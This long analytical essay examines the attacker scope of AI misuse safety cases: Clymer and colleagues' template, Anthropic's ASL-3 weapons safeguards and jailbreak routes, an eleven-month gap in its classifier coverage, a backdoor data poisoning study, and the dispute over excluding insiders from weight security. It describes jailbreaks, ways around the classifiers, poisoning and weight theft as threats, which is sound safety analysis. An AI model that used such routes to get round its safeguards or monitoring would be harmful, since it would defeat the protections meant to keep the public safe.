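These definitions exclude an experienced microbiologist, two amateurs working together and a lone amateur with $50,000. Only a novice can make an "attempt", so the number a in the formula can't include any of them.

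The safety case justifies its time limit by assuming that a novice needs at least two weeks to succeed. A reviewer could disprove this by finding a faster method. The safety case gives no reason for the $30,000 figure or for considering only individuals, so a reviewer has no justification to disprove for either choice.

The exclusion also appears in the paper's summary as a claim, C1, that the assistant cannot pose the relevant risks "aside from helping novice actors perform misuse attempts through pathway Y". A reviewer could challenge C1 with a trial in which experienced biologists did better with the assistant than without it.

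In the full safety case, C1 is the claim that the assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only through pathway Y. This version omits the word "novice", so it does not exclude a skilled team that uses pathway Y. C2, the claim that the risk through pathway Y will stay below the threshold, therefore has to cover the skilled team too, but the developer's evidence for C2 is all about novices. A reviewer of the full version can object that the evidence does not support the claim, while a reviewer of the summary has to object to the scope. The authors probably meant the same thing in both places, but in a real safety case the difference could determine whether the developer had to produce evidence about skilled teams.

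The full version supports C1 with a single line of evidence, "Expert assessment of dangerous capability evaluation results". Capability evaluations can show what the assistant can do, but to conclude that skilled people would gain little from it, the experts would also need to know what those people can already do without it.

The safeguards and tests are also designed around a novice, so a developer who wanted to include skilled attackers would have to change them. Red-team members have to be more competent on average than novices and have at least a novice's resources. The developer buys a jailbreak on the black market if its price falls below what a novice might spend, so a richer attacker could still buy one that costs more. Experts judge that novices gain nothing from more than three answered requests a day, which may not be true of a team with its own laboratory.

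The argument includes skilled people as a source of jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues expect that people with no harmful plans will find and share jailbreaks, which novices will then use. The red team's searches are partly meant to catch these jailbreaks. The argument does not cover skilled people who want to use the jailbreaks themselves.

### What a missing group does to the total

If several groups of attackers could use the assistant, the total uplift is the sum of the uplift to each group. Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, the safeguarded assistant raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.0001, and each success kills 1,000 people. That adds 100 × 0.0001 × 1,000, or 10 expected deaths a year. Suppose skilled teams make only two attempts a year, but the assistant raises their chance by 0.004. That adds 2 × 0.004 × 1,000, or 8, for a total of 18. A developer who counts only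 novices in effect sets the number of skilled attempts to zero. The total then falls to 10, and the assistant passes if the threshold is 15.

The developer may leave out the second term if it is close to zero, which C1 is supposed to establish. But the full version of C1 is too weak to do so. Read literally, it rules out only other pathways that could push the risk above the threshold on their own. If the skilled teams used a different pathway from the novices, their 8 deaths would be below the threshold of 15, and so would the novices' 10. A developer could then defend both C1 and C2 even though the total was 18 deaths.

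### Poisoners, thieves and employees

Clymer and colleagues dismiss some other attackers while giving evidence for claims about different subjects. One is a person who poisons the model by planting text in its training data to make it misbehave. They discuss this attacker when arguing that the assistant will behave the same after release as it did in tests. They consider poisoning implausible because nobody who might do it is "plausibly motivated to assist novices in developing pathogens".

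That reason concerns motive, not ability. Four months later, the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* reported a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers tested one attack on models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They needed as few as 250 documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden phrase that triggers unwanted behaviour, and larger models did not require more. The AI Security Institute noted that almost anyone can put such text on the internet.

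The study doesn't refute the authors' reason, but it leaves motive as the only basis for the exclusion. The authors consider only whether a skilled group would want to help novices. Such a group might poison a model for its own use, which the remark about motive doesn't address, and the definition of a novice excludes the group as a user. The reason is also specific to pathogens. A developer who adapted the template to cyber attacks would need a different one, because skilled criminals do sell hacking tools to amateurs.

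The last main claim, C3, is that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence is the developer's commitments and a judgement that no actor "outside of the developer" seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That evidence does not cover an employee who switches off a classifier. The authors may have expected the developer's procedures to prevent that, but they don't mention this threat, so its exclusion is undeclared.

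C3 also doesn't cover a thief who copies the model's weights. Copying them doesn't change the assistant that the public uses, so C3 would remain true even if the thief ran the copy without any safeguards.

### How far the authors' caution goes

Clymer and colleagues do not explain why they chose novices, but the choice suits their method. The developer's estimate is cautious only if the red team is better at evading safeguards than the attackers. A company can easily hire people better at this than an amateur with $30,000, but it would struggle to hire a team better than a state intelligence service.

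The authors call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and list six assumptions, some of which they say are false, although a developer can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that attempts are independent, but a single shared jailbreak could help many novices at once. They warn that the method fits badly where there are many routes to harm, because a set of test requests may not represent them all, and where an attacker needs only a few requests or can cause harm quickly. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a post about the paper, the AI Security Institute describes the argument as one path among several and expects some developers to need stricter thresholds or different threat models.

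They also argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. This is a reasonable defence of the formula, because a reviewer who thinks 100 attempts a year is too low can change the number and see how the result changes. It is a weaker defence of the choice of attackers, because the formula has no number that a reviewer could change to account for the people it leaves out.

Later work casts doubt on whether a developer can safely model only novices, at least for cyber attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of attacks by attackers ranging from amateurs to state groups. For seven, they estimated that the best AI systems at the time increased the risk. They did not find that AI consistently helped less skilled attackers more.

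Murray and colleagues also let AI change the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes and the damage per attack, as well as the chance of success. All four contributed to the increase in risk. Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts and the damage constant, so their formula would not count a novice who tries only because the assistant makes an attack look easy.

The numbers from Murray and colleagues are tentative. Nine human experts estimated the effects of AI in one of the risk models, and the researchers used language models in the role of experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They also can't tell from their results how much an experienced biologist would gain from an AI assistant. But the study shows that researchers can estimate the risk from skilled attackers with much the same factors,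 so a developer need not leave those attackers out just because the formula was written for novices.

### What the Institute asks developers to state

The Institute had already advised developers on how to describe their attackers. In February 2025 it published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, along with a template of questions for developers to answer. Its summary post, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, sets out five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes those safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

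To illustrate the first step, the post says that a developer whose rules forbid malicious cyber attacks could turn this into a requirement that "safeguards must prevent users from being able to use the model" for such attacks. As written, the requirement applies to every user, including an intelligence agency with a paid account, so no developer could honestly claim to meet it. The Institute adds that it is "valuable" for such claims to include the threat actors considered and any assumptions. Naming the attackers would narrow the requirement to one that a developer might be able to show it meets.

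Clymer and colleagues follow this advice by defining the novice and listing their assumptions. But a developer could also follow it by writing only "novices". In the post, the Institute doesn't suggest that developers name the attackers they leave out, explain why, or say who should deal with them. It does say in one sentence that its own advice doesn't cover security measures against model theft.

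The Institute also sees value in sharing the developer's justification with outside reviewers and publishing a redacted version. Reviewers could then object to the choice of attackers, but the post does not describe how a developer should respond. The Institute said in 2025 that it expected to update the principles. Its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 shows no new edition of the principles or the example safety case.

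GovAI, a research organisation, goes further on attackers in its report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. It sketches "safeguard levels" for judging whether a system's safeguards are adequate against different threat actors. With these levels, a developer could report that its safeguards were adequate against a lone amateur but not a trained team. GovAI also recommends judging each version of a product separately, because a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers.

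This is especially important for the programmes GovAI recommends, which would give vetted researchers access to more of a model's scientific abilities. Clymer and colleagues mention a similar arrangement for university virologists in an appendix. A virologist who passed the checks and then decided to misuse the model would have fewer safeguards to evade. She would also be too experienced to count as a novice, so the example safety case's risk estimate would exclude her attempt.

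## Anthropic's argument for its weapons safeguards, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with an argument of the kind that Clymer and colleagues sketched for a hypothetical developer. Anthropic's tests could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, requires a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for such a model. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that Anthropic's protections against misuse met this standard.

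The main protection is a set of classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, hires firms to look for jailbreaks on black markets, and retrains the classifiers when it learns of a new jailbreak. After vetting by Anthropic, customers with a legitimate need can use Claude without the classifiers.

### How Anthropic read its own standard

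The policy requires safeguards that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic concedes that this could mean blocking every path to harm, or blocking the main paths with complete reliability. It chose a weaker reading, under which it would identify the "most salient and high-likelihood paths" by which AI could help individuals obtain and use CBRN weapons, and put significant obstacles in those paths. It counts only the harm that AI adds beyond what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023.

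Anthropic argues that the policy does not require perfection, and that its rules on quickly repairing jailbreaks assume that some will get through. It says that when it made the commitment, almost anyone could find a universal jailbreak for any AI model, and that it wanted to end that.

This is a fair answer to anyone who expects complete reliability, which no safeguard could provide. Limiting the standard to likely paths is more questionable, because an unlikely path could still account for much of the risk if it led to enough deaths. The formula from Clymer and colleagues would include such a path in the total. Anthropic writes that nobody can yet estimate the expected damage with confidence, and it gives no total that a reviewer could dispute.

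### Two assumptions about the attacker

Anthropic assumes the attacker needs "substantial and persistent guidance", meaning dozens of questions over weeks or months. It also assumes the attacker wants a type of weapon its classifiers cover. It believes these assumptions are "highly likely to capture the bulk of the risk".

The assumption about time comes from consultations with biosecurity specialists at Deloitte and SecureBio, among others. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a companion document, describes making such weapons as skilled work that often fails and usually has at least one step where people get stuck, so a novice would keep coming back for advice. Anthropic therefore "provisionally excluded" from its main analysis threats that don't involve weeks of interaction. Anthropic admits that a novice might get a good plan in one short session and carry it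 out alone, and that it has no confident view of how likely this is.

Much of the argument depends on the assumption that an attacker needs months of advice. Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. Such an attacker would keep losing access, but one who needed only an afternoon of advice could wait for a day when a jailbreak was available.

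Anthropic's evidence gives some reason to doubt the assumption. An appendix describes a trial of 24 people who had scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours, over two or three days, to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight used only the internet, eight used Claude with no safeguards, and eight used a protected Claude with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the group with only the internet, which suggests that the jailbreak spoiled the model's answers, although groups of eight are too small to detect a modest benefit. But the group with the unprotected Claude did significantly better, so a few days of help were enough to improve a novice's plan.

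Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists a similar two-day trial in which people using an unprotected Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people without it, yet every one of them made critical errors. A better plan is still far from a weapon, so the trials don't refute the assumption about time. But they do show that short use gives some uplift in planning, which is the possibility Anthropic set aside.

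The assumption about weapons defines the attacker by what the safeguards focus on. Anthropic warns in its summary that protection is weaker against "approaches to CBRN weapons different from the ones we've focused on", but does not say which approaches those are. According to a footnote in the companion document, the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. The deployment standard concerns all CBRN capabilities, so someone who read only the main document could easily think the classifiers would also stop a person making a nerve agent.

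The definition of the capability that triggers ASL-3 also excludes trained virologists, because it covers only the ability to help "individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds". Anthropic doesn't list this exclusion among its assumptions about the attacker, so readers have to infer it from the definition.

### Seven ways to get weeks of help

Anthropic then lists seven ways in which an attacker who fits the assumptions might get sustained help:

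| Variant | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|
| 1. Uses a publicly known universal jailbreak | The most likely route, but the safeguards should make such jailbreaks rare and short-lived |
| 2. Finds a private universal jailbreak | Unlikely, because the attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters and other testers did |
| 3. Gets a private jailbreak from someone else | Unlikely, because the seller would have to avoid every buyer who might report it, and buying it adds a risk of detection |
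| 4. Exploits a trusted customer's exemption, or steals that customer's access key | Unlikely, because Anthropic vets these customers, monitors their use and watches for leaked keys |
| 5. Steals the model's weights for private use | Very difficult for "the vast majority of attackers" |
| 6. Uses a stolen copy that someone else has made widely available | Unlikely, because theft is hard and Anthropic would probably notice the copy and act |
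| 7. Gets help by none of these routes, for example through harmless-looking questions | Unlikely, because the classifiers are designed to block this too |

Anthropic's reasons for calling variants 2 to 7 less likely vary in strength. For variants 2 and 3, it relies on bounty hunters finding the same jailbreak soon after the attacker does. Nine months later, Anthropic called variant 2 "plausible" but gave a better reason for discounting it. Extensive testing had found few universal jailbreaks, and many of those exploited overlapping weaknesses, so one repair might also stop jailbreaks that nobody had reported. For variant 5, Anthropic's phrase "the vast majority" leaves out some thieves, whom its weight-security standard excludes.

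Anthropic judges each route separately and gives no probabilities. If each of the six less likely routes had an independent 5% chance of being open to a given attacker, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one was open. A reader can therefore accept that each route is unlikely to be open without accepting that the chance of at least one being open is small.

### What the red-team results measure

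Part of the evidence comes from a public challenge in which Anthropic asked people to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic graded each answer against a list of expected details and gave the participants feedback. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four went on to get answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that the four needed 50 hours on average, and that none needed fewer than 33. People who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours to get the last.

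This is good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find. But if one of those four had published the method, anyone could have used it, so variant 1 also depends on quick repairs. Anthropic tested such repairs by training a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of an earlier exercise. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour, although putting it into service could take days. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that repairs had taken longer than it had hoped, and that it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since the launch.

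Anthropic acknowledges that participants in the challenge faced earlier classifiers, while the ones that protected customers were smaller and were meant to block fewer harmless requests. It does not list as a limit that the challenge was about chemical weapons, while the classifiers at launch covered biological ones. It did test the launch classifiers on biology questions. They blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks recorded during an earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for a previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of attempts. That is reassuring, but the test used recorded attacks, and a person could adapt their attacks to the new defence.

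Anthropic also slightly overstates one result. It writes that a model without safeguards scored "consistently much higher" for detail than the jailbroken answers. This is true for seven of the eight questions, but on the second question the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points and the model without safeguards averaged 4.4.

The challenge measures how hard it is for someone using the ordinary protected product to get many answers. All 339 people got at least one, so the same data suggest that an attacker who needs only one answer would have a much easier task. The result gives no information about people who can use the model without classifiers.

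### Public exclusions and private reasons

Anthropic's disclosure is clearer than most of the earlier examples. Anthropic states in its summary that protection is lower against attackers who need only a little guidance, explains why it thinks these attackers matter less, and admits that it is unsure. Buyers of Windows 2000 had to search several documents to find anything as clear.

Anthropic also connects the exclusions to a plan for review. It promises to watch for changes in how long an attacker needs the model, the number of potential attackers and the complexity of the route to a weapon. If Anthropic learns of a meaningful change in these or other listed factors, its Responsible Scaling Officer must investigate and act within 30 days. The officer must also consider the factors before Anthropic releases a substantially different model or puts an existing one into a new kind of product.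 The company reassesses the whole argument at least once a year.

An outsider would still find it hard to challenge the scope. The policy requires a "compelling case" that Anthropic has sufficiently mapped the threats. In the table that matches each requirement to its evidence, the only entry for this one is "Details of our threat models are internal only." Anthropic explains in the companion document that publishing the details might encourage people to attempt misuse.

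That is a good reason to withhold the names of pathogens and the steps for making them, but a weaker one for withholding how many of the specialists thought a novice would need weeks, or whether any of them thought two days would be enough. A critic would need those facts to dispute the exclusion. Anthropic also gives no values for its review triggers, whereas Buhl and colleagues do in their sketch. Its officer decides which changes are meaningful, and an outsider can't tell when that decision is due.

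### Eleven months without classifiers

In another Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the blocking classifiers had never run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers for training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a detailed account. The gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, and lasted until April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they exchanged around 133 million messages and answers with the models.

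Anthropic had relied on outside vendors to vet these people. It now writes that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". "CB-1" appears to refer to the first of Anthropic's two weapons threat models, which concerns individuals and small groups with limited resources who want a known type of weapon. The safeguards were built to stop these attackers. Anthropic adds in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them the access they needed.

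The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and the system from recording what they would have flagged, so no reviewer saw that traffic.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had written in the affected period:

| Result of the review | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
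| Written by Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Written by contractors during red-teaming exercises | About 378 |
| Others | 62 |

Staff read all 62 others and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served both harmful and harmless purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

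The review makes widespread misuse unlikely, but it is weakest for the group of transcripts most likely to include an attacker's. A malicious person who had taken a red-teaming job would have had a convincing excuse to ask about weapons, and their transcripts would have gone into this group, of which staff read about 8%. If 30 random transcripts from the group contain no misuse, a reader can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in ten of the whole group do, which could still be more than 30 transcripts.

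ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading, notes that the reassurance drawn from short conversations rests on the view that a useful amount of help takes weeks of repeated interaction. But contractors could have had weeks. They averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, and someone with a job lasting several months could have asked one question a day in separate short conversations. ai.rud.is also describes Anthropic's case for keeping customers' data for 30 days, which is that the development of a biological weapon may show up only across many requests that look harmless individually, and this reasoning applies to contractors too.

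thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to the assumption itself. An attacker may be stuck on one particular step, and a single good answer could then make a large difference. Anthropic's companion document lends this some support, since it describes weapon-making as a process that often has bottlenecks. If the objection is right, the shortness of the conversations is not much comfort at all.

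Anthropic also corrected its earlier assessment. In February 2026, with the gap still open, it had rated its contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". According to The Next Web, it now rates the risk at that time as low, and admits that the earlier assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had believed. That admission matters more to the argument than the absence of detected misuse, because it casts doubt on whether Anthropic knows everyone who can reach its models.

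### Whether the 2025 lists could have exposed the gap

None of the seven variants describes a contractor whose job gives access to an unprotected model. Variant 4 is the closest, but it concerns customers Anthropic deliberately exempted. Anthropic called this variant unlikely because of its own vetting and monitoring, neither of which applied to the contractors.

Read literally, Variant 7 includes them, because it covers an attacker who gets help "despite not doing any of the above". Anthropic dismissed this variant, arguing that the classifiers would block such attempts, but they blocked nothing on the feedback platforms. An entry this broad can include attackers without prompting anyone to think of them.

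In a footnote, Anthropic comes closer to describing the actual failure, in which the classifiers were off for the contractors every day for eleven months. It writes that if its output classifiers were ever down and harmful requests got answers, it would treat this as somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak available. It expected such events to be rare. Anthropic seems to have meant temporary breakdowns, since it raises the possibility while estimating how many days a jailbreak would be available.

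For later reviews, Anthropic promised to "inventory our deployed models across different surfaces", meaning the products and systems through which people use a model, and to check whether it could still apply the classifiers on each. This inventory was the list most likely to have revealed the gap. If it had included the feedback platforms, a simple test with a forbidden question would have shown that nothing was blocking it. In February 2026, Anthropic described running such a test, sending identical prompts to Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to confirm that all three blocked the same content, but it didn't mention the feedback platforms.

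Anthropic had also cut back on another way it might have noticed the problem. In 2025 it described offline monitoring, in which slower and more accurate classifiers search past conversations, as an "important backstop". By February 2026 it had lowered the priority of this work because the results had not been useful enough. More monitoring of customers might not have caught the gap, since the flag had also stopped the logging on the feedback platforms.

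An outside reviewer had very little evidence that the argument excluded the feedback workforce. Anthropic mentioned contractors only as testers and suppliers of information, and it wrote that it vetted the users whose models ran without classifiers, so a reader would naturally conclude that everyone without classifiers had been vetted. Anthropic didn't declare the exclusion and seems not to have known about it. With the Nimrod, the hazard was in the log but nobody assessed it properly. Here, Anthropic listed the ways an outsider might defeat the classifiers, but apparently never listed everyone who could use a model without them.

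Another failure occurred on the feedback platforms in April 2026. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, which again ran without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and shut off the access within 90 minutes. The 2025 list includes a stolen key, but only one belonging to a trusted customer.

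### Trained scientists and state-backed users

Anthropic had overlooked the contractors, but its focus on novices rather than trained scientists was deliberate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) explains the reason more clearly than the 2025 documents did. Tests had shown that Anthropic's 2025 models were far from able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, so the company directed its safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. Anthropic writes that the evidence no longer supports the same assurance for its current models.

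The September document describes five cases of working scientists who used Claude for research that could also serve a weapons programme. Several had state support or links to military institutions. Most reached Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, through resellers or servers in the United States. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant to cause harm.

| Research | What the classifiers did |
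|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the original request for help with a grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the researcher on weaker models, which lack these classifiers |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and software for optimising them | Largely allowed it |
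| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Largely allowed it |

The first two cases suggest that the classifiers work on the subjects they were built for, even against experts, though they partly moved the work elsewhere. The researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two models that Anthropic had judged too weak to need ASL-3 protection. Anthropic estimates that they provided mainly clerical help. In the chikungunya case, the scientists used Claude through a platform whose developer built a system to send requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The threat had in effect passed to another AI company, which could act only after Anthropic or someone else told it.

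The last three cases fall outside the 2025 assumption about weapons. Anthropic says that the classifiers let the venom and toxin work through "by design", because they are meant to keep novices from obtaining known mass-casualty weapons. In the smallpox-related case, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application, including the hypothesis, experiments and doses, in about an hour. A grant application is not a weapon, but the case shows that an expert may get substantial professional help without weeks of interaction.

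The five cases do not refute the assumption that a novice needs weeks, because none of them involves a novice. They also do not show how common dangerous work is, because Anthropic selected them as notable and could include only people it had caught. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

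In 2025, a reviewer who objected to leaving trained scientists out would have had to argue that they might want to use Claude and might benefit from it. The cases now provide direct evidence that they want to use it, since they went to some trouble to get around Anthropic's regional blocks. There is also some evidence that they benefit. In February 2026, Anthropic still judged that its best model could not give substantial help to well-resourced groups developing new kinds of weapon, though it called this threat model especially uncertain. By August, The Next Web reports, it accepted that its models might give such attackers significant uplift.

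Anthropic had meanwhile rewritten the threshold for that category. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" these attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, which Anthropic says its models can't yet do. thezvi considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. The concern is justified, because a model could save an expert team a year of work without replacing any of its members, and proof of this would not show that the model had crossed the new threshold.

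Anthropic has responded with broader classifiers on its newest models. But it concludes from the toxin cases that no classifier can reliably tell a drug designer from a weapons designer when both ask the same technical questions, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biology is through programmes for verified users. The argument would then have to include trained scientists as people to be vetted, and variant 4 would matter much more. By February 2026 a single life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other users also had them, not counting government staff with security clearances. The more exemptions Anthropic grants, the more its argument will depend on the quality of its vetting, for which it has published far less evidence than for its classifiers.

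## The dispute over Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders

Vetting customers does not stop a thief from copying a model's weights, so ASL-3 includes a second set of requirements, the ASL-3 Security Standard, under which Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed this standard by excluding the insiders with the easiest access to the weights. People outside Anthropic objected that month and again in November.

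### Two lists and a footnote

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic states which thieves the standard covers:

| Type of attacker | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state groups | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from flaws nobody has yet reported |
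| States | Programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Insiders | "Internal employees" | Sophisticated and state-compromised insiders (in a footnote) |

Anthropic excludes the strongest states and non-state groups because "further testing" should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". Anthropic tests whether the model is well below the next capability thresholds, one of which concerns substantial help to a state weapons programme. The exclusion therefore depends on a test that the model could fail. Anthropic's reason also covers only harm that the thieves do themselves. If a group stole the weights and sold copies, the model could reach the novices whom ASL-3 is meant to stop.

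The same reason would not justify excluding Anthropic's own staff. An employee with a science degree, a grudge and no weapons training is much like those novices, so the model might help him a great deal. Anthropic dealt with employees separately, in footnote 11.

In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk", and that footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an engineer working secretly for a foreign intelligence service. In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic promised controls only against "basic" insider risk and excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

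Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as one who has persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither persistent nor temporary access. The definition of a sophisticated insider depends on access rather than skill, despite the label, so it includes a new graduate who works on those systems but not a skilled hacker on the sales team. The two definitions also overlap, because an employee who has no access but could request it fits both. That employee is in scope as a basic insider and excluded as a sophisticated one.

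Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It argued that the "relatively small number of employees" able to steal a model did not significantly affect that risk. For AI that automates AI research, its main concern was sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which generally requires no theft. Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision" on its page of policy updates.

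### Greenblatt's objection

Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The next day Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the revision might not be minor. Nobody outside the company knew how many employees could get the access described in the footnote, and Anthropic had not explained what it meant by "systems that process model weights". Greenblatt thought the phrase might cover a large share of the technical staff if it included everyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface.

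He also argued that excluding employees weakens the protection against attackers who remain in scope. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot withstand its own staff may not withstand a criminal gang. The easiest way for employees to judge security is to ask whether they could steal the weights themselves, but the new footnote leaves them no grounds for complaint if they conclude that they could.

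Greenblatt also disputed the reasons in the change log, arguing that people might steal a valuable model for motives unrelated to weapons and that copies could then spread. This is a good answer to Anthropic's point about the small number of employees, because one thief can supply many users. Anthropic had listed a widely available stolen copy as one of seven ways to get sustained help, but considered it unlikely.

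The timing made him suspect that Anthropic had found it could not meet the older standard. He acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary protections that were too burdensome to keep, and said that other companies had made weaker security commitments. He also thought the lower standard was defensible when the concern was amateurs making weapons, but not for AI that could speed up AI research.

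Anthropic still had controls on the insiders it excluded. Its report on activating ASL-3 described a system in which employees who need the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for temporary access. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. The footnote means only that Anthropic did not claim these measures would stop a dishonest engineer, though they would hinder one. Without a count of the excluded insiders, outsiders could not tell how much that omission mattered.

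### Habryka and the cloud companies

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, asked who counts as an insider. He had sent Anthropic a version of his argument a month or two before publishing it in November.

Habryka began with the list of attackers in scope, which includes corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for their customers, so Anthropic's weights must be on machines in many of their data centres. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, its espionage team could falsify access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine under its control. A competent team with unlimited physical access could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy.

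He anticipated two replies from Anthropic. It might count cloud staff as "insiders", but everyone he had asked took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic. Or it might place the cloud companies among the ten or so exceptionally capable non-state groups. He thought this unlikely, because the theft would need no new attack methods and too many other organisations had similar skills.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for cloud companies. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton then said in a brief email that the May revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. The two replies are compatible, since Anthropic could apply the same standard with the same exclusions everywhere.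 But only the second explains why a theft ordered by a cloud executive would not break the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also said the May revision excluded this threat. He pointed to a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and argued that people with authorised access form a natural category, whoever employs them, because they are all hard to defend against for similar reasons. He added that a company has its own interest in keeping this group small and vetted. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

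Karnofsky's best argument is that the main threat at this level of capability came from individual terrorists and small groups, which he thought security against most opportunistic attackers would contain. The policy's reason for excluding strong attackers supports him. Google already has capable models, so stealing Claude would add little to its ability to do harm.

Habryka has the better reading of the text. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" and justified the exclusion on the grounds that few "employees" could steal a model. In its requirements for less capable models, it puts the insider risk programme under "Workforce" and covers vendors separately under "Supply chain". Habryka also cited answers from several people and two AI models that matched his reading, but this is weaker evidence because he chose whom to ask and how to word the question. Commenters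 who checked RAND's report on securing weights found that it nearly always mentions only employees when it discusses insiders.

He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think attempting such a theft worth the risk within a year. He didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, and wrote that he mostly wanted the policy to mean something.

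### Tens of people or thousands

Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and the people he had asked had expected it to cover 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that insiders at Anthropic would outnumber those outside it, and said he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to systems that process weights, not to authorised access to the weights themselves. A data-centre technician might have access to those systems without permission to see the weights. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access and was not sure, "even after asking around", why Anthropic had worded the footnote that way.

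By then the two men had discussed three possible meanings of "sophisticated insider":

| Meaning | Size of the group | Is a theft by cloud staff in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own people with access to the systems | 50 to 100, as Habryka and others had expected | Yes, as corporate espionage |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to the systems | 2,000 to 3,000, by Habryka's estimate | No |
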